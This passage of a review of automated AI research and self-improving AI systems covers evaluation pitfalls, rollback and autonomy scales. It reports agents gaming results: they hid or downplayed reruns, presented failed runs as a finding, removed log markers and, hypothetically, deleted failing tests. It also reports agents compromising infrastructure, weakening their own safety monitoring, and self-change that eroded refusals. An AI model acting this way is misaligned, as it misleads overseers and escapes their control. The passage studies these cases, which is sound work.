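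On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the technique's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from older work. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many identical runs looks like progress even if the method does nothing. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report. A laboratory relying on such research would have to check every result, which would use up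 much of the time saved.

The standard was high because researchers published this technique after finding that it worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 GPU hours would probably fall short of it too. But Fable 5 couldn't match the original score even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only problem. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably memorised the technique, got the best score among the agents by partly rebuilding it, but it also fell short of the paper's score.

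### One laboratory, stage by stage

The large laboratories publish few details about data, architecture or training methods. Researchers at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing disclosed more when they built a language model with 7.39 billion parameters, releasing its weights, code, data and training logs. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) also describes what agents did at each stage.

An agent cleaning training data, for example, writes filters, runs them, checks what remains and revises the filters until the data meet the requirements. Agents also launch training jobs, read the logs and change the settings after a failure. In one case they examined how data moved through the storage system and changed the training software to match, which made training substantially faster. Another agent records the team's meetings and passes the resulting tasks to other agents.

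Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy on 11 tasks. They used the team's own scale from L1 to L5, which differs from the four levels in this report. At L2, AI carries out procedures that people specify. At L3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At L4, it plans and repeats work on its own towards goals that people set, and at L5 it also sets the research goals.

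| Task | Range of ratings | Ratings of L4 or L5 (out of 9) | Level the team agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | L3–L5 | 8 | L4 |
| Deployment | L2–L4 | 8 | L4 |
| Evaluating the model | L1–L4 | 7 | L3 |
| Finding data | L1–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Writing low-level routines for the chips | L3–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Managing the computing cluster | L2–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Generating synthetic data | L3–L4 | 1 | L3 |
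| Cleaning data | L2–L3 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing training and inference software | L2–L3 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | L1–L3 | 0 | L2 |
| Designing the model's architecture | L1–L3 | 0 | L2 |

The ratings are personal judgements, and the contributors sometimes disagreed widely. One contributor rated evaluation L1, while seven rated it L4. For four tasks, most contributors chose L4 but the team settled on L3, so the boundary between L3 and L4 is unreliable. The gap between operations and design is much clearer. Of the 18 ratings for architecture and learning algorithms, 15 were L1 or L2 and none was above L3.

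Slow feedback may explain part of this gap. An agent can see from a log within seconds that a job has crashed, but comparing designs for the model's attention layers takes much longer. The team trained each design on 10 billion tokens with eight GPUs, which takes about 36 hours at the speed it reports for the design it chose. A design that does well in this test may still do worse in the full training run, which used more than 4 trillion tokens.

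Evaluation is partly automated. The ZGCM Team's diagnostic test runs the model through 2,503 questions in two to three minutes, with no person involved. Language models drafted questions and scoring programs for the test, but people had to settle disagreements and approve important changes. The team found that using models alone was not enough, because they could repeat their earlier assumptions and miss errors they shared.

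The study covers one small model, and the people who built the agents' workflow also rated it. The team also points out that high autonomy doesn't imply good work. Unlike the percentages from Anthropic and OpenAI, though, the study compares all the main stages on one scale.

### Choosing the direction

OpenAI sorted the text its research agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories. Agents did more of every type in August 2026 than in January, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The small share doesn't prove agents are bad at planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out. But OpenAI states directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

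Its staff had used that last power in July. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that training depended on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the GPU time used for Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by another 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total amount of training hardly fell.

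Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude could make some research choices itself. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

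Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people did badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of moments when a researcher is going off course, the model wins half of all comparisons when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5

This gives w ≈ 0.68, so on these figures Claude would match a researcher overall only if the researcher was going wrong about two-thirds of the time. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%, because every model was tested on the same moments.

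Epoch AI has tested AI models' judgement on its own work, which includes planning research, running experiments, designing charts and writing short articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job.

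In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such mistakes are especially harmful when a laboratory improves itself, because a false finding can determine which experiments it runs next.

In November, Epoch published another test that included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

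Epoch's tests slightly understate what AI can already do there. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, the average score covers only harder work.

### Forecasts of full automation

OpenAI's March 2028 deadline is the most specific date from a large laboratory, but it is a target rather than a neutral forecast. The target is an AI researcher that works under human supervision, not full automation. OpenAI bases its optimism mainly on the growth in its agents' use and success rates. It also declared that it had met its September 2026 goal on time, though this would be stronger evidence if someone outside the company had judged the result. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the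 company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the same occasion to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic gives no year for closing the loop. It relies partly on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a human would take. That length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026. The table projects both rates forward from March 2026, counting 40 hours as a working week.

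| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| March 2027 | 96 hours (just over 2 weeks) | 39 hours (about 1 week) |
| March 2028 | 768 hours (19 weeks) | 129 hours (3 weeks) |

By OpenAI's deadline, then, agents might complete half of the projects that take several months, or only half of those that take a few weeks. The projection is becoming harder to check, because METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Agents also don't choose METR's tasks, so completing longer ones doesn't show that agents can decide which projects are worth doing.

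Favaro and Clark reply that this may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. They also think research judgement may improve with training, as other abilities have, but they accept that it might not, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress first. They think the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction.

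*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gave an earlier date than OpenAI's. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers later that year. The group also extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumed that better AI would speed up the research behind the next model. They have since moved their estimates to later dates.

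Epoch AI's forecast is less precise. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his own job, and it failed every task. He predicted that by the end of the decade it would no longer fail them all. Owen and Bye concluded in October that AI was still far from automating AI research, but that progress had been exceptionally fast. They plan to repeat their test with new techniques, which would show directly whether agents are getting better at inventing training methods.

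## How does a system know that a change is an improvement?

Forecasts of automated AI research assume that an evaluator, either a person or a program, can tell a better system from a worse one. The evaluator's mistakes do more harm at each higher level. At level 1, a person can still reject a bad patch that passed its tests. At level 2, the tests alone determine what goes live. At level 3, a bad change that gets through may shape every later change, and at level 4 it can spread to components that nobody was testing.

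Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. They rank the available signals by reliability. The examples below apply their ranking to the invoice agent.

| Signal | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A proof that the parser never returns an impossible date | It covers only the property that someone wrote down |
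| Running the code (tests, compilers, benchmarks) | Old invoices with known dates | A wrong patch can pass if the tests miss the fault |
| Learned judge, such as another model | A model rates each extracted date | The judge makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them |
| The model's own signals, such as its confidence | The agent reads a date eight times and keeps the commonest answer | It can make the same mistake all eight times |

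Further down the table, reliability falls but coverage rises. For example, a model can attach a confidence score to anything, including whether an apology to a customer was tactful, which nobody can prove.

### Do gains follow the ranking?

Chen and colleagues observe that systems improve more where their signals are stronger, but they call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Strong signals exist mainly in mathematics and programming, so a comparison across fields can't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the subject. A better test keeps the tasks the same and changes only the signal.

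In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models on 89 command-line tasks. Each model revised its own harness over five rounds. When the models had only their own reading of their past attempts, their average success rate fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. When they also had test results, it rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. As predicted, the models did better with test results, but both changes are small.

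In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems for three rounds. One version learned from solutions that reached the correct answer, the other from solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's answers. On problems of medium difficulty, selecting by correct answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three runs. Selecting by majority vote raised it by 4.0 points in one run and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two.

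On harder competition problems, though, checking solutions against the correct answers added only 1.8 points, in a single run. The gain was 13 to 16 points when a stronger model wrote the solutions and the same check filtered them. Even a good evaluator can only choose among the changes it receives, so a strong signal doesn't guarantee a large gain.

Some gains also need no checking. Chen and colleagues cite a method that improves a model's programming by training it on samples of its own code. Such training may mostly make a model more consistent at things it could already do. Xu and colleagues found that the original model had occasionally solved every problem that their self-trained models newly solved, although the informative evidence comes from only nine problems.

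In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues also cite, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but rose again after a single outside check in the third round. This measures how much the answers changed, not how good they were. The ranking seems right about which signals are safe to rely on, but it is a poor guide to how much a system will improve.

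### The best of 80 equal variants

Even an honest test can make a useless change look good. Suppose an agent produces 80 variants of itself, none better or worse than the original, and each solves 50% of tasks in the long run. The company runs each variant on 200 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. One variant is as likely to score too high as too low. But the company keeps the highest of 80 scores, and the highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean:

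2.43 × 3.54 ≈ 8.6 points

The chosen variant appears to solve about 58.6% of tasks, although nothing has improved. The apparent gain grows with more variants and shrinks with more tasks.

| Equally good variants | Apparent gain with 200 tasks | Apparent gain with 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 80 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |

Variants of one agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so luck usually adds less to the best score than it would if their results were independent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points in 80 iterations is much too large to be luck alone, but luck alone could easily produce a gain of five points in a search of that length.

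Real variants do differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. In their simplest version,

genuine share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the variants' true scores and e is the measurement error. With a spread of 2 points and an error of 3.54, the share is 4 / 16.5, or 24%. The best of 80 variants then appears 9.9 points better than the average variant and is really 2.4 points better.

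The winning variant is an improvement if the average variant is as good as the version in use. If the average variant is 5 points worse, the winner appears 4.9 points better than the version it replaces but is actually 2.6 points worse.

Proposed changes often make a system worse. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that were not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

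When a loop used 16 questions to choose among rewrites, its final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one set of runs, where a model sorted bank customers' queries by topic, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could be chance.

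### Held-out tasks, repeated runs and equal budgets

The simplest remedy is to keep some tasks out of the selection. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used to choose between rewrites. This required about a tenth more evaluation and removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, which is as much as many loops gain, so confirming an improvement of two or three points takes a few hundred questions. If the company keeps trying new versions until one does well on the held-out questions, those scores become biased too.

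Another approach is to require stronger evidence before accepting each change. *PACE* (2026) stops keeping every change that scores higher and instead uses a statistical test that limits the chance of accepting a useless one. The limit applies to each decision, so false acceptances can still build up over a long run. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, some their own and some from the literature, and none reliably produced a better system by the end. A rule strict enough to reject changes that scored higher by luck also rejects small real improvements. Held-out tasks are therefore more useful for measuring how much a system has improved than for speeding up its improvement.

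Test results can also vary between runs when the system has not changed. Xu and colleagues tested an unchanged model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer to each. On the second run, it failed nine problems it had previously solved and solved six it had previously failed. The model was set to give its most likely answer every time, so in theory the results should have been identical. Most of the difference came from the way the server groups requests, and processing them one at a time removed three-quarters of the changes between right and wrong answers in a direct comparison. Running an unchanged copy through the same tests therefore shows how much apparent change the tests produce on their own.

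The order of tasks can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines agents that write and store lessons as they work through a series of tasks. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. A lesson from an early task can mislead the agent on the next one, and a single run in a favourable order would not reveal this.

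Improvers need equal budgets to be compared fairly, because more searching usually finds something better. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models that revised agent harnesses both got better results when their time limit rose from 24 to 48 hours. An improver that runs twice as long can therefore beat an equally good one.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the method that Lin and colleagues had used to evolve a coding agent's harness. Five rounds of evolution give the agent five attempts at each task, so they gave an agent with a fixed harness five attempts too. The agent with the fixed harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, and the one with the evolving harness solved 79.0%. They then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the chosen harnesses on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

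This seriously challenges published gains in harness evolution, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of a few points. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of the original method that searches elsewhere for good harnesses, because it would have been hard to tell whether a gain came from improving a harness or from finding a better one.

The results were very different on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. Letting the agent revise its harness during each game, with the same limit on actions, raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The games give frequent feedback and leave plenty of room to improve, and the agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. But each harness was used for only one game, so the gains are evidence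 that the agents adapted quickly, not that they built a harness that is better in general.

Han and colleagues suggest two versions of the comparison between old and new improvers described earlier to test a claim that the improver itself has got better. If both receive the same stored experience, the comparison shows which makes better use of it. If each gathers its own experience within the same budget, the result also depends on how well each chooses what to try.

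### What repeated change damages

A change can pass all these checks and still do harm that the tests don't cover. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let a coding agent revise its harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks, which raised its success rate from 82% to 94%. They then had it revise the harness for adding new features, and after five rounds its success rate on the original bugs fell to 32%. When the second job was writing tests instead, the agent lost almost all of its ability to fix bugs, as did another agent that used a different evolution method.

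The model was the same throughout, so the harness caused the new failures, not a loss of programming ability. For test-writing, the agent had learned to make a temporary fix, confirm that its test detected the difference, and then undo the fix. This is good practice for writing a test, but it leaves the bug in place when the task is to repair it. Zhao and colleagues traced 87% of the new failures to checks, constraints or reminders that suited only the later task.

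The second stage scored the agent only on its new job, so nothing prevented it from losing its ability to do the old one. A company could include some old tasks in every round, but this would require more testing. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) proposes a more selective version. Each of an agent's skills has its own lasting tests, built from past successes and failures, and later edits to the skill have to pass them.

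Rerunning old tasks also reveals accidental damage. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent whose saved versions all attempted the same 80 earlier tasks. A faulty edit to the code that assembled the model's messages made the agent fail many tasks it had previously solved, and it still failed one of them after the error was gone.

An average can hide such losses. In one training run by Xu and colleagues, accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but 106 of 1,163 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. With an unchanged model, about eight did so in the same test. The researchers had chosen problems that the model could only just solve, so the rate would be lower on ordinary ones.

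#### Misevolution

Refusing harmful requests is also an ability a system has before the change, and tests of coding skill rarely measure it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for self-change that leads to unintended harm without an attacker. They let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Before collecting them, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

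The study compared a prompt with the strategies to one without them, so part of the drop may come from adding any long block of coding advice. Other experiments in the study show more specific causes. In one, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then refunded an unreasonable request and got a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

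In another experiment, an automatic search improved a coding workflow by having the model write three solutions and choose one. But the selection step favored detailed solutions, including more complete malicious programs, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

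A later paper, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the self-change causes the harm by pairing each evolving personal assistant with a copy that can't change itself. In one example, the evolving assistant turns feedback on one task into a general rule, then follows the rule later and discloses access information that the recipient doesn't need. The unchanged copy keeps the information private. The results are good evidence that ordinary feedback can cause such failures, but they can't show how often it does, because Das and colleagues searched for sequences of tasks in which only the evolving assistant would fail.

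*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent completes a task unsafely and saves the method as a skill. A safety check on the final answer comes too late to stop this, so the paper recommends checking skills from the time the agent writes them until it reuses them.

Safety tests can also raise false alarms. Xu and colleagues first measured refusals with ten prompts and found a 10-point drop after training, but the drop disappeared when they used 50 prompts. With ten prompts, one changed answer moves the result by 10 points.

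### Why the judge has to be outside the system

A model that judges its own changes may prefer them because they are its own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that language models give higher scores to text they recognise as theirs. The bias is hard to remove because training makes a model assign high probability to its own typical phrasing, and that same high probability seems to raise the score. Using a panel of different models as judges reduces the bias, but only to the extent that the models differ, and many were trained on similar data.

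*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that self-preference isn't always a mistake, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own work to a weaker model's every time. To measure the bias, researchers need an independent way to tell which answer is better. A company that uses one model to both write and approve its agents' changes usually doesn't have one, so it can't tell from the scores whether the agents are improving or only matching the judging model's preferences more closely.

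A system's own signal can be badly misleading, as one training run by Xu and colleagues shows. The model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Late in the run, the majority became more unanimous and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Meanwhile, the model was falling into endless repetition, and the share of its test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. Tracking only the majority vote would have suggested good progress.

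The problem gets worse if the system can edit its evaluator. Suppose the invoice agent passes 27 of its 30 tests and deletes the three it fails. It now passes 100%, and the remaining tests can't reveal those failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that removed the markers from its log exploited the same weakness. The problem also occurs outside small experiments. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

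*Who Improves the Robot?* therefore separates two evaluations. The improver uses the first to accept or reject changes in every round, and the system may revise it, for example by adding the tests for ambiguous dates. The second, which is used to check every revision of the first, is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the system can't read, train on or change. When people add tasks to this second set, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, so they have to retest earlier versions or compare all versions on a part of the set that never changes.

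For the invoice agent, the outside judge could use suppliers' statements and the bank's record of payments. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for using such evidence from other systems instead of the agent's own account of what it did. This evidence arrives later than test results, since a supplier may take weeks to complain. A practical design would run quick internal tests on every change and use the outside evidence to check whether those tests still predict good payments.

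An outside judge can still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe loops that use sound measurements to pursue a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. If the company's main problem has become fraudulent invoices, an agent that reads invoice dates perfectly will get a perfect score and still pay the fraudulent ones on time. Someone has to notice that the goal needs to change, because tests of date-reading won't show it.

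### What rollback can and can't undo

Rolling back may not fix an evaluation error, because the earlier version may no longer be safe or the system may choose the wrong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* on programs that check whether they have permission before they act.

Language models edited these programs to run more efficiently. One edit stored each permission and checked it again only when the user's access token changed, and the edited program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that somebody else could withdraw the permission without changing the token. The edited program kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the original, which checked every time, still worked correctly.

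An archive held all the versions with their old scores. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because its score from before the change was still high, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. Rerunning the tests fixed the choice in all 48 runs, but 6 of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe on separate tests that combined events in new ways, so new scores help only with the behavior that the tests cover.

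An earlier version should therefore be tested again before it is restored. If the invoice agent went back to February's date parser in April, it would be running code that passed every test in February but misreads the supplier's new format. If no saved version passes, the safe choice is to pause the system.

Rejecting bad changes isn't enough either. When the current program and every proposed replacement failed, a rule to keep the current program left an unsafe program running. Reverting to the original program restored safety each time.

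Repairs can also work better when they start from the original code. Zhang and colleagues gave three models 42 failed programs to fix. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed code, but only one when they edited the original. The difference varied between models, and one repaired everything either way. The edits were still beneficial with these precautions in place. In the main experiment, systems that tested every change fully, or rolled back only to versions that passed current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

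Rollback restores only the parts of the system that someone kept a copy of. If the customer-service agent gets its old instructions back but keeps its memory of the high rating, it can learn the same bad habit again. Rollback also doesn't undo effects outside the system. In one group of runs by Zhang and colleagues, every program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited ended up correct, but some of the programs had acted without permission along the way. Rollback can't unsend an agent's private emails or undo an injury caused by a robot. Actions like these have to be checked beforehand, even if a good earlier version is ready to take over.

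## Where do current systems sit?

Researchers have published several scales for self-improving AI, and "L2" means something different on almost every one. In *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, an L2 system only suggests changes, which people check and apply. On Han and colleagues' scale for robots and other physical AI, an L2 system has revised how it learns and uses the revision in later rounds. A claim that a system has reached L2 is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

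### The published scales

The oldest of these scales, from Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), runs from self-modification at the bottom to "strong" recursive self-improvement at the top. Neither of these two levels depends on who approves the changes.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* defines five levels by how much of the improvement cycle a system completes alone, whether it can rewrite its improver, and how widely its improvement works. At L1, people make every change. At L2, the system drafts changes or finds faults, which the survey treats as a precursor to self-improvement. An L3 system proposes, tests and applies changes to its model, harness, data or trainer, but its improver stays fixed. An L4 system can also rewrite its improver, but only within a limited field. An L5 system can do so across many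 changing fields.

Chen, Wang and Qu classify systems by what improves and who checks the improvement. What improves may be the system's behaviour in use, its policy through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. There are three options for checking: a person reviews each change ("human in the loop"), people control deployment and audit the results of an automatic signal ("human on the loop"), or the system does everything itself ("closed loop"). Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they cover are "human on the loop".

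*Who Improves the Robot?* uses a scale from L0 to L5 for robots. A robot at L0 keeps no change it made on its own, either because it adjusts only during a run or because people direct the process. Levels L1 to L4 combine two distinctions.

| What the robot changes | Gain on one task | Gain across several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How it acts | L1 | L3 |
| How it acts and how it improves | L2 | L4 |

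L5 requires independent evidence that the robot's improvement process becomes more effective from round to round. To test this, the old and new improvers have to start from the same robot, with the same experience and budget. Otherwise, the new improver could look worse only because it started with a better robot. A robot that already completes 95% of its tasks has little left to gain, however good its improver is.

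Han and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim. L0 is adaptation that disappears at a reset, L1 is a retained gain, L2 is a retained revision of the learning process, and L3 is a controlled test in which the revised process beats the old one. They record human involvement separately, so a robot that engineers help every day can get a higher grade than one that runs alone in a simulator.

Chen, Ge and colleagues also define levels from L0 to L3, but for agents that work with images. At L0 the agent follows a fixed workflow, and at L1 it can revise the workflow during a task. At L2 a fixed updater, U₀, makes lasting changes to the model or harness. At L3 another procedure, Γ, uses past experience to refine the updater. Γ itself may stay fixed, which is sensible because requiring it to change would call for another procedure to refine it, and so on without end.

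The most widely reported scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan, Liu and colleagues released in September 2026. The scale runs from L1, where people do most of the development, to L5, where the system can revise its own improvement mechanism.

The table gives the nearest equivalents among the four levels used here, plus level 0 for systems that don't change themselves. The matches are approximate because the scales measure different things.

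| Scale | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | No match | No match | Self-modification | Strong recursive self-improvement, if the ability to improve grows | No match |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4, or L5 if it works across many fields | No match |
| Chen, Wang and Qu | No match | Human in the loop | Human on the loop, or closed loop | The same rows, if the improver also changes | No match |
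| *Who Improves the Robot?* | L0 | L0 | L1 or L3 | L2 or L4, or L5 with proof of growing gains | No match |
| Han and colleagues | L0 | L1 or higher, since approval doesn't affect the grade | L1 | L2, or L3 after a controlled test | No match |
| Chen, Ge and colleagues | L0 or L1 | No match | L2 | L3 | No match |
| Duan and colleagues | Lowest levels | Lowest levels | Below L5 | L5 | No match |

"Human on the loop" fits level 2 only loosely. During an experiment, the system may keep hundreds of changes that nobody has read, which is level 2. But if a person then decides whether to deploy the final version, the change to the deployed product is level 1.

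None of the scales has a separate place for level 4, where a live platform coordinates changes across many components. In *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, a system that changes its model, harness and data together is still at L3 if its improver is fixed. A platform that could change every part of itself would still fall short of L5 if it handled only one kind of task, such as processing invoices.

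### One agent on several scales

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, could be at L2, L3 or L4, depending on the scale. The grades below come from applying each scale's definitions to the published experiment.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The four levels | Level 3 | The code it edits includes its own |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | L3 or L4 | Part of its improver is fixed |
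| Chen, Ge and colleagues | L2 or L3 | Part of its updater is fixed |
| *Who Improves the Robot?*, ignoring the need for physical experience | L3 or L4 | Its gains cover several tasks, but part of its improver is fixed |
| Han and colleagues | L2 | Edited agents make later edits, but nobody has run a controlled test of the improver |

Most of the disagreement is about whether the improver includes the agent that makes each change or only the fixed procedure around it. Chen, Ge and colleagues require an update to use a component of the updater that has itself been modified, and the edited agent arguably qualifies.

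Han and colleagues give the Darwin Gödel Machine a low grade for a different reason: it has not been compared with a control on an equal budget. The version closest to a control, in which the first agent made every modification, cost less than half as much as the full system. A test with equal budgets could therefore raise the system to L3 without any change to its code.

*Hyperagents* has a better claim to L3 on that scale because it compared the old and new improvers directly, though it may not have given them equal amounts of computation.

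### *The Last AI Built by Humans*

Thirty-five researchers wrote the paper, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* gives the paper's release date as 10 September and links the work to the rising cost of developing AI models, which self-improving systems might reduce.

The scale measures autonomy, but *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from results by distinguishing two versions of L5. A system at "structural L5" changes its improvement mechanism, passes the change on to later versions and reuses it. "Effective L5" also requires evidence from an independent assessment, with comparable budgets, that the later versions are better.

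If the invoice agent rewrites its repair routine and uses the new one for a year, it meets structural L5, even if the new routine is slightly worse. To establish effective L5, the company would have to test both routines on the same faults with the same budget and have someone else judge the repairs. *Hyperagents* provides good evidence of structural L5, since later versions of its system inherit and use changes to the meta agent. Its evidence of effective L5 still has the gap noted earlier, a possible difference in the amount of computation used.

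Press reports give only a rough idea of where most systems sit. In September, Huxiu's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) placed most systems at L2 or L3, where they look for their own improvement strategies and decide what experience to acquire. In November, Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) concluded that the evidence mostly fits L2, with some at L3, applying L2 to agents that change their harnesses and L3 to experiments in which a model edits its own weights. The two articles assign nearly the same levels but seem to define them differently.

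A statement about "most systems" also depends on which systems the writer counts. Most agents in use are at level 0 on the scale used here, but most of the research described in earlier sections is at level 2 or 3, since researchers rarely write papers about agents that stay the same.

Grading a whole company is even harder. Google has both a security agent whose patches need a developer's approval and AlphaEvolve, which keeps or rejects programs based on automatic scores. A single grade could describe the company's typical system, its most autonomous one, or the one it has published most about, and these could be two levels apart.

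### The case against a single ladder

*AI4AI Survey* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) warns against collapsing independent dimensions into one ladder of autonomy, as *Who Improves the Robot?* reports. The survey records what a system improves separately from whether its gains hold on tasks it did not use for improvement.

Self-evolution varies along at least four dimensions. Autonomy is how much the system does without people, and scope is how much of itself it can change. Self-reference means that it can change the part that makes the improvements, and generality means that its gains extend beyond one kind of task. If each were a simple yes or no, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. A ladder that starts with none of these properties and adds one at each step includes only five.

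Some of the other eleven combinations are important. The table compares three systems from earlier sections.

| System | Person approves the main changes? | What can change? | Can the improver change? | Do gains carry over to other work? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory and its models | Yes | Weights, data, trainer, harness and tools | Yes | Widely | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | One codebase | Partly | To another coding benchmark | 3 |
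| ScienceClaw | No | Skills and tools | No | Only slightly | 2 |

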